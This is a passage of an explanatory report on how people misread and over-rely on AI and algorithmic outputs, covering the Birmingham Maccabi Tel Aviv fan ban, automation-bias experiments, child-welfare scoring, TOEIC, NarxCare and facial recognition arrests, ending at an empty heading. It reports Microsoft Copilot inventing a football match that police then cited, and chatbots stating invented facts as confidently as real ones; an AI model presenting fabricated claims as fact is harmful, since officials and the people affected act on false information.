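In October 2025, officials in Birmingham, England, had to decide whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police recommended barring them, largely because of disorder around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. The recommendation went to a Safety Advisory Group, a panel the city council convenes for such events. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

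*Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), written for the government by the chief inspector of constabulary, sets out the order of events. The force's first briefing to the group, on 7 October, was broadly accurate. The group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and on 10 October a senior officer replied with a letter that contained several false statements. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa to give visiting fans no tickets. When the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, it had a longer police document, which mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

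Several people could have caught the error by checking football results. The IOPC, which investigates police misconduct, is examining an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the document. Senior officers approved the document anyway. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence", and that the advisory group should have questioned claims about events that were on the public record.

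The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping". In January he said it came from a Google search and the force did not use AI. Six days later he corrected this in writing. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot, whose use was apparently unauthorised.

If the staff member thought Copilot had found a record of the match, they misread its answer, which is interpretation bias, but if they knew it might be wrong and passed it on anyway, they relied on it too much. The published evidence doesn't show which happened. By the time the claim reached the senior officers, it was a line in a police document with nothing to show that a language model had written it, so even an officer who understood such models well had no particular reason to be suspicious.

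The part AI played in the ban is also easy to overstate. The invented match first appeared eight days after the group's decision, so at most it helped to keep the ban in place, but OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, describes the false report as leading to the ban. AI is more likely to have influenced the ban through the letter of 10 October, since the committee found that some of the letter's claims came from an AI search. Other errors had nothing to do with AI. Guildford described the claim that 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam as a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits an existing view, had influenced the force's assessment. The force might well have recommended the ban without Copilot, so the answer under the chain-of-harm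 test is probably "maybe".

The Home Secretary declared that she had no confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026), and he stepped down that month. The force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot. In August 2026 the IOPC told Guildford, three officers and the staff member that it was investigating their conduct, but it has not yet made any findings. Police in England and Wales had already paused the use of AI in court statements that June because of concerns about accuracy (IBTimes UK, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, 2026).

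### Ways to prevent misreading

The easiest remedy is better wording. Carol's caseworker could see this message instead of "high risk": "Of 100 claims flagged like this one, about 15 were fraudulent. Phone the claimant before changing the payment." This gives the caseworker a probability and makes clear that nobody has investigated yet. Amsterdam's label "investigation worthy" was better than "high risk" in one respect, because it described what to do rather than what sort of person the applicant was. The Loomis case suggests that a written caution may be less effective than better wording. An office can test new wording before adopting it by showing two groups of caseworkers the same claims under different banners and asking how many in 100 they think are fraudulent.

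Displaying uncertainty helps only if the reader knows what the uncertainty is about. UNIDIR gives a hypothetical example of a monitoring system that estimates how unsure it is of a person's identity, and a user who mistakes that figure for the probability that the person is a terrorist. A language model's statement that it is fairly confident is itself generated text, so a deployer should check how often such statements turn out to be right before letting staff depend on them.

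Linked sources make checking easier, but somebody still has to open them. In the Australian report, some of the digital identifiers for cited articles led to a different article or to none. Software can catch many of these errors. Citations to real studies that don't support the claim, a problem Judge Cooper also raised about the American grant documents, are harder to catch because somebody has to read the studies.

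Training people can correct false beliefs about what an output means, but those beliefs may not have been the main problem in these cases. Many of the people involved presumably knew that chatbots invent things, since the South African drafters were writing a policy on AI and the American lawyers had a professional duty to be accurate. A rule requiring someone to look up every reference before publication would probably have helped more than training. Checking the 67 South African references at two minutes each would have taken a little over two hours.

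Shin tested a second check to catch omissions. A separate model received the original scenario and GPT-4o mini's narrow report, and had to point out any critical finding the report had left out. This raised the number of scenarios in which the serious finding was reported from none to all 24. In another 24 scenarios with nothing serious to find, the second model raised three false alerts. That is a good result for a small trial, but at that rate, if only one case in 100 contained a hidden danger, an office would get about 12 false alerts for every real one, and staff might start ignoring them.

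Asking a broader initial question also reduces omissions, but it can lead models to report things that aren't there. In a related test, Shin showed models 11 medical images and asked them to describe everything, including anything artificial. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36 percent of the images, although none contained one. The Claude models did so in 0 to 18 percent.

### Whether to blame the reader or the design

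UNIDIR suggests that, at least for weapons, interpretation bias may be better described as a user failure, because the system did what its developer built it to do. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* similarly concludes that some biases require the user to make an adjustment. But UNIDIR notes that developers rarely specify exactly what their models' outputs mean, so it is hard to blame users for misreading them.

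One way to decide whether the user or the screen is at fault is to count how many people make the same mistake. If only one caseworker in 20 reads 0.97 as a probability, that caseworker needs training, but if 15 do, the screen is at fault, even though the manual explains the score correctly. The firm knew what the number meant and put the explanation where few caseworkers would see it while they worked. The town shares the blame, because it could have asked what the score meant before buying the system and tested the screen on its own staff.

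Generated text is a harder case. Chatbots often present invented facts as confidently as real ones, which is a design fault. But a police force has to check what it puts in an official assessment, whether the claim came from Copilot, a newspaper or a colleague. Most of the blame in Birmingham and South Africa therefore seems to belong to the institutions, where several people handled a false statement and nobody checked it. Judging a member of the public the same way would be unfair. If a claimant asks a benefit office's chatbot whether she can take on extra hours and it answers wrongly, she may have no practical way to check, and the office chose to let the chatbot answer her.

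## Over-reliance on AI advice and the limits of human review

Agencies often defend an AI system by saying that a person makes the final decision, as the VA did with its contract tool. That is reassuring only if the person would notice the system's errors and overrule them. People often don't, even when they understand what the output means.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when a caseworker stops an honest claimant's payment because of a flag, even though the payslips in the file are in order. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system gave no warning. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, discuss the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the software failed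 to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. They also point out that the bias doesn't require AI. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because managers trusted a faulty accounting system, even though it was unlikely that hundreds of them had started stealing.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion. They tend to reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement, even when the advice is more reliable. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. Over-reliance, aversion and selective adherence can all occur in the same office at the same time, and reducing one may make another worse. Caseworkers told to trust flags less will probably dismiss some correct flags along with the wrong ones.

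### How often people follow wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The members of the public were aged 25 or under, had been to university, and came from nine countries, including the United States. They were among the 9,000 adults surveyed for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

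In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and members of the public in 9.0 percent. These figures understate the problem because the advice was right in many of the trials. The researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when the advice was wrong.

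The researchers suggest that military training and courses on AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public. That is hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which is better evidence of good judgement. The public hardly distinguished between a tested adviser and an untested one.

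Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which the researchers count as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the aversion. The researchers analysed about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that used office work. Participants, 2,784 people in the United States, saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants marked each suggestion correct or incorrect, and half also had to supply the right figure for any they rejected.

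Participants who had to supply the figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of automation bias, but leaves out that the extra work did not reduce overall accuracy (68 percent with it, 66 percent without), because participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong.

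Detection depended far more on the kind of error. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught 31 percent. They also overruled correct suggestions they didn't understand. For example, 79 percent of participants rejected a correct figure that depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence.

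About 1,200 participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Their distrust helped because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. With a system that is right 95 percent of the time, the same distrust could easily do more harm than good, so this result doesn't show that an office needs sceptical reviewers.

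### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

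The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, since civil servants may differ from the public in other ways. If the scandal did make officials more alert, the effect may fade as they forget it.

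*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive risk scores. Judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so the racial gap in detention grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more. A tool can therefore increase disparities through the way judges override it, however good its scores are.

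The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. They then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Some chose alone, while others had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

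The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before the choices began, Germans had tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italian ones.

Following the generic AI may have been in the professionals' interest, so their choices don't necessarily show automation bias. They earned more if the people they chose performed well, and the generic AI was somewhat more accurate on the data used to build it. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A bank's loan officers might do the same, and telling them to watch for errors would not stop them, because they wouldn't regard a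 profitable recommendation as an error.

### The child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence for human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

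The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often recording zero where the records showed something else. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the reports labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the hotline staff had noticed real problems.

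"Wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have displayed, and that score may itself have been a poor guide to a child's safety. Staff were also worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and they showed no clear tendency to discount the high ones except at the very top of the scale. Some families may therefore have faced an investigation partly because of the fault.

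De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things probably helped. Staff could still hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers don't know whether someone hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Beck and colleagues tested whether people accept wrong suggestions at all, without comparing the algorithm to a human adviser. People who trust human and algorithmic advisers equally, but too much, would therefore show strong automation bias in the second study and none in the first.

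How well reviewers catch bad advice also depends a good deal on what else they know. The hotline staff had the call and the records, and the cadets had a guide to aircraft shapes. The people checking emissions figures had the table but often lacked the expertise to interpret it, and they did poorly on the errors that required that expertise.

How people respond to AI advice also depends on the task. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias has involved tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a disease, which have a right answer that a person could in principle find. Algorithm aversion appears mainly when people predict someone's future behaviour, where even the best model is often wrong. Checking a benefit claim can involve both kinds of task. A reviewer can verify Carol Dunmore's stated income with a phone call but can only predict whether she will commit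 fraud next year.

A system's record also affects reliance, though researchers disagree about how. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, people will review more consistently accurate systems less carefully. Bengio and colleagues report that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, but in the emissions experiment it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect.

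### What human review assumes

Human review is meant to stop an AI system's mistakes before they hurt anyone. Relying on it assumes that reviewers have the ability, time and information to spot errors, that they are free to overrule the system, and that somebody checks the reviewers. Each of these assumptions has failed in some cases, and people have been harmed as a result.

In 2014 the BBC exposed organised cheating in TOEIC, an English test that many foreign students in Britain took to renew their visas. Some candidates had paid others to take the speaking test for them. ETS, the American company that owned the test, used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on recordings filed under different names. Two trained listeners then had to confirm each match.

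Press reports and campaigners often say that 97 percent of the tests were suspicious. The National Audit Office confirmed this figure in its 2019 investigation, but the figure combines two findings of very different strength. ETS classed 58 percent of some 58,000 tests as "invalid", meaning that the software and the listeners had matched the voice. It classed another 39 percent as "questionable" without a voice match, mostly because they came from test centres with many invalid results.

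The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, began cancelling visas on this evidence. The National Audit Office found that the department lacked the expertise to validate the results and did not at first ask an independent expert. The listeners could hear that two recordings had the same voice, but not whether a test centre had filed a recording under the right student's name. Much of the cheating was real, and an expert whom the Home Office later consulted thought false matches were rare. But nobody knows how many innocent students lost their visas, because the people who could have stopped the process couldn't tell which accusations were correct.

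Reviewers may also lose the ability to spot errors. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which doctors became about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI within three months of starting to use it. An agency that relies on experienced staff to catch mistakes will eventually have to replace those staff with people who have always had AI support.

NarxCare is a commercial system that many American doctors and pharmacists see when they look up a patient's prescriptions. It turns records of opioids and other controlled drugs into scores, including one for overdose risk. In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in *Wired* how a hospital stopped giving opioids to a woman with severe pain from endometriosis and how her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing her NarxCare report. Vets had prescribed controlled drugs for her two sick dogs, and the database listed those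 drugs under her name, which was the most likely reason for her high score.

Her doctors could have found this out by asking her about the prescriptions. The company says that a score should not be the sole basis for a decision. But a busy doctor may see no reason to investigate a number that looks like a medical result, and the score came with no information about the dogs. High caseloads cause similar problems elsewhere. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a tool that assesses recorded job interviews and may underrate people who aren't native English speakers. The person overseeing it may never notice if there are many applicants and little time for each.

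The NarxCare case also shows that a reviewer who is formally allowed to overrule a system may not be free to do so in practice. A doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score may have to justify the decision to regulators if something goes wrong, whereas a doctor who refuses rarely has to explain anything. Allegheny County's rule was a milder version of this, since staff needed approval to disagree with a mandatory label but not to agree with it.

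The clearest example is the US Army's Patriot system, which tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it misidentified two allied aircraft, and three people died. In at least some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the attack, and a person did. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the Army's guidance, which made automatic engagement the default, and to its training, which consisted of drills rather than practice in judgement. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system "without question", so they were poorly prepared to use their authority to refuse an attack.

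The US Navy's manuals for AEGIS, an air-defence system, warned crews that parts of it could fail, and several trained sailors took part in identifying each aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian boats at the time, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly tracked a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew mistakenly reported a military one that was descending, and nobody compared their report with the system's data in time.

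Peacetime agencies have more time for such comparisons but seldom make them. DWP, for example, judges its advances model by whether staff refused the request, which assumes the staff were right. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove automation bias influenced an overseer when people disagree about which outcome would have been fair.

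Human reviewers can catch an AI system's error and still not prevent the harm. In October 2025 a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. The school district's security staff, who had the authority to overrule the system, looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal, who didn't realise it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student. The company that makes the system said that it had worked as intended, which is true of the detection and human check but not of what followed.

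### When review adds errors

Human review can make results worse even when it catches many mistakes. Suppose a system errs in 10 percent of cases, and a reviewer accepts 60 percent of its errors and overturns 5 percent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of them but also overturns 45 correct outputs. That leaves 105 errors, five more than the system makes alone.

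If e is the system's error rate, a the share of its errors the reviewer accepts, and o the share of its correct outputs the reviewer overturns, then:

error rate after review = e × a + (1 − e) × o

This reviewer improves the results only if the system is wrong in more than one case in nine.

| System's error rate in the cases reviewed | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
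| 20% | 16% |
| 85% | 52% |

The last row is close to the earlier example of a fraud tool running on ordinary claims, where about 85 of every 100 flags were wrong. In that example, the same reviewer would clear 1,980 honest claimants and wrongly release 45 fraudulent claims. A system with a low overall error rate can have a very high error rate among its flags, so an office will usually gain much more if people review only the flags than if they review everything. However, nobody then looks at the unflagged cases, where errors of omission occur.

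The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which an office may reasonably dispute. If stopping an honest claimant's rent money is ten times as bad as missing a small fraud, a reviewer who makes more mistakes in total could still be worth having, as long as the extra mistakes are the less serious kind. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way whatever the system's error rate. If people grow less careful as a system improves, they will accept more of its errors, though they may also overturn fewer of its correct outputs.

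### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm themselves. They make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, because the promise of a human check calms objections, and they shift blame from the officials who chose a tool to the operator who failed to catch its mistake.

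Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the system went into use. He doesn't want the systems to decide without people.

Staff in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores in real and serious cases, which counts against any claim that oversight never works. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should design their systems to help people find mistakes, because technical faults will always occur. The case is a weaker objection to Green's proposal to require evidence that oversight works. The county's staff had unusual advantages, and such a rule would favour agencies that gave their own staff the same advantages.

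Another reply is that a human decision-maker has uses besides catching errors. Someone can explain the decision to the claimant, listen to circumstances that no form covers and answer for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats such accountability as a condition of meaningful control, under which a system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The reply is a good one where such a person exists, but a caseworker who signs for a decision with three minutes per file and no access to the original records would be taking the blame for something she had little power to change.

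An agency can test human oversight before a system is in use, even though there are no real decisions to study yet. It can give its staff old cases with known outcomes, add the system's advice to half of them and compare the results. That would take a few weeks. Green's demand for proof before a system is used therefore seems practical for any system important enough to need a human check, and oversight without such tests has a poor enough record to justify it.

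### Ways to make review work better

An office can ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice. Bengio and colleagues report that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract the habit of settling on the first suggestion. The participants in the West Point experiment all answered before they saw any advice, which may have kept their reliance low, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much this helped. Deciding first saves the office no time, because somebody still has to work through every case, and people may defend their first answer against good advice. A sensible compromise is to withhold the advice in a random sample of cases, which also shows how well staff decide without it.

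Another method is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills" of this kind, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 26 and 54 percent, which is an imprecise but useful estimate. The planted errors must resemble the real ones. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82 percent of swapped digits but only 31 percent of errors that required knowledge of the rules, so a test using only swapped digits would have overstated their ability to catch other errors. The office should also plant errors in invented or closed files, so that a missed error doesn't cost a real claimant money.

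Many agencies already record how often staff overrule a system, but this override rate is easy to misread. In the worked example, the reviewer overrules 85 of 1,000 outputs, and 45 of those overrides are mistakes. The override rate of 8.5 percent still looks almost ideal because it is close to the system's error rate of 10 percent. A rate near zero is more informative. It suggests that nobody is really reviewing, unless the system is almost always right. To learn more, an auditor has to re-examine a random sample of both overrides and acceptances without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided. Breaking the overrides down by group would also reveal a pattern like the one in Kentucky.

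None of this helps much if staff have reasons not to disagree with the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Joint Research Centre's findings, recommends giving staff clear guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on their own decisions and possible biases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overruling the system must not damage anyone's career, as it might if it slows down a caseworker whose manager counts files per day. An office could go further and require equally detailed written reasons for accepting and rejecting a flag. In the emissions experiment, people avoided the option that required extra work, so requiring equal work for both should at least remove the incentive to agree.

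## Facial recognition arrests, where all three sources meet

Police facial recognition also relies on human review, because a detective has to decide whether a match is good enough to act on. The software compares a picture of an unknown person with a gallery of stored pictures of known people. A wrongful arrest can result from the faces the software learned from, a picture much worse than those its developer tested, or an officer who misunderstands the result. Several of these faults can occur in one case.

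### One search, from camera to warrant

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon for this, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. Dillon is suing with the support of the American Civil Liberties Union. Most of the details here come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit, so they are allegations rather than findings.

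The search began with a bad picture, which an officer had taken by using his phone to photograph a computer screen playing the restaurant's surveillance footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, whereas galleries mostly hold posed pictures, such as mugshots and driver's licence photographs. If a developer tested its software only on posed pictures, using it on one like this risks transfer context bias.

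The software turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. In training, developers adjust the software so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce different ones. Training data bias can enter if the pictures include few faces from some group.

Next, the software compares the template with every template in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score. FACES, a system available to at least 196 law enforcement agencies, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If a gallery contains only mugshots, the software can falsely match only people police have arrested before, so any unfairness in past arrests carries over. This skew is in the pictures the software searches, not those it was trained on, so strictly it isn't training data bias.

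The software returns a list of candidates ranked by score, sometimes dozens or hundreds of faces. At most one is the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the gallery, all of them are innocent. Scott O'Connell, the officer leading the investigation, apparently never saw such a list. In his notes, he recorded a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, which a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had passed on. An officer who reads that number as the probability that Dillon was the culprit is misreading it, an error called interpretation bias.

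O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon, O'Connell answered, "I'm convinced it's you." If that is accurate, O'Connell also showed automation bias, since he set aside evidence against the match.

Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had not witnessed the whole encounter but thought the man was a regular customer. She was "100% percent sure" that he was Dillon. Her identification is much weaker confirmation than it seems, because the software had picked Dillon for resembling the man in the footage, and police had picked the other five for resembling Dillon. Dillon was therefore likely to be the closest match to the man she remembered. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches, and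 in more than half of them a witness picked the software's candidate from a set of photographs.

The warrant application cited the match and the manager's choice. According to the complaint, the application left out Dillon's denial, the distance to his home, the manager's remark about a regular customer, and a licence plate camera search that found neither of his vehicles in the county. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

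Dillon's lawyers have since asked to amend the complaint. Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, reports that in the new version they trace the 93 percent match to a search by a patrol officer at the sheriff's office. Three days after that search, an analyst in the same office ran the picture through several face-matching programs "with negative results", and nobody told O'Connell. The city opposes the amendment, and the judge had not ruled by early December 2026. Jacksonville Beach police have said prosecutors decide whether any warrant request goes forward.

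### Why a 93 percent score is not a 93 percent chance

A similarity score measures only how much two faces look alike. Some programs give it as a percentage and others on a scale from zero to 1,000. To work out the probability that two pictures show the same person, an officer would also need to know how often strangers score that high, how many faces the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them.

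The size of the gallery matters most. If one in a million comparisons between strangers scores above the threshold, a search of 10 million faces yields about ten false candidates. If the culprit is in the gallery in half of all searches, and the software finds him nine times out of ten when he is, the average search yields 0.45 true candidates, however large the gallery is.

| Faces in the gallery | False candidates per search | True candidates per search | Share of candidates who are the culprit |
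|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 98% |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 38.5 million | 38.5 | 0.45 | 1% |

The software and threshold are the same in every row, yet a candidate is almost certainly the culprit in the smallest gallery and almost certainly innocent in the largest. The top candidate is more likely to be the culprit than the others. But because the culprit is missing from the gallery in half the searches, even the top candidate would be the right person at most 45 percent of the time on average.

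The numbers are invented, but police experience has been roughly similar. In June 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that his force's software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if officers relied on it alone. This was a rough guess, which he gave while defending the software's use alongside other detective work.

Many police systems return a fixed number of candidates without applying a similarity threshold, so an officer receives a list even when nobody in the gallery looks much like the suspect.

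### Error rates by group

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its largest study of differences between demographic groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from mugshots, visa and other immigration applications, and border crossings. When comparing two pictures, many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces between 10 and 100 times as often as white faces. In searches of a gallery of many pictures, false match rates were particularly high for African American women.

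Some algorithms developed in Asian countries showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. That suggests the gap comes partly from the faces in the training data, though NIST did not have that data and could not confirm it.

A tenfold difference in false match rates can have a large effect in a gallery search. Suppose a gallery holds 8 million people from one group and 2 million from another, and false matches occur only within a group. If the rate is one in a million for the larger group, a search for one of its members yields about eight false candidates. If the rate is one in 100,000 for the smaller group, a search for one of its members yields about 20, even though that group has only a quarter as many faces in the gallery.

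Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested software that British police use. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), NPL mixed pictures of volunteers into a large set of other faces. In searches made after an event, the software found the right person every time if the pictures were good. When cameras scanned passers-by at the recommended threshold, false alerts did not differ significantly between ethnic groups, but Black people received more false alerts at lower thresholds.

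An older program, which police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database, did much worse in NPL's test, which the British government published in December 2025. At one of the lower thresholds it tested, NPL measured how often the program returned a candidate when the person searched for was not in the gallery.

| Person searched for | Searches that produced a false candidate |
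|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for Black women was about 25 times the rate for Black men, so the average for Black people understates the problem for Black women. *The Guardian* reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Some of the lost matches would have been false, but nobody could say how many. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

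Better algorithms have therefore narrowed the gaps considerably, at least where police have installed them. NIST found that the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. In its searches of a gallery of 26.6 million photographs, the rate at which the best algorithms failed to find the right person fell from 4 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. But a police force benefits little if it keeps an old program or lowers the threshold on a new one.

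Good results on good pictures also don't show how well the software performs in police work. A test on mugshots can show very little about how it handles a phone photograph of a screen. The laboratories' error rates don't include mistakes by the person who picks a candidate from the list. The ACLU puts the average error rate of professional face examiners at about 30 percent on simulated tasks of this kind. To measure the accuracy of the whole process, a police force would have to record every search, including those that led nowhere, and later find out which candidates were the right people.

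### Robert Williams

The first widely reported wrongful arrest of this kind took place in Detroit in January 2020. Police were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the software flagged an old driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the search had returned 243 photographs, of which his was the ninth. The person running the search judged it the best match. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours.

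In effect, the contractor repeated the software's comparison of a video with a photograph. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match followed by a photo line-up.

### Angela Lipps

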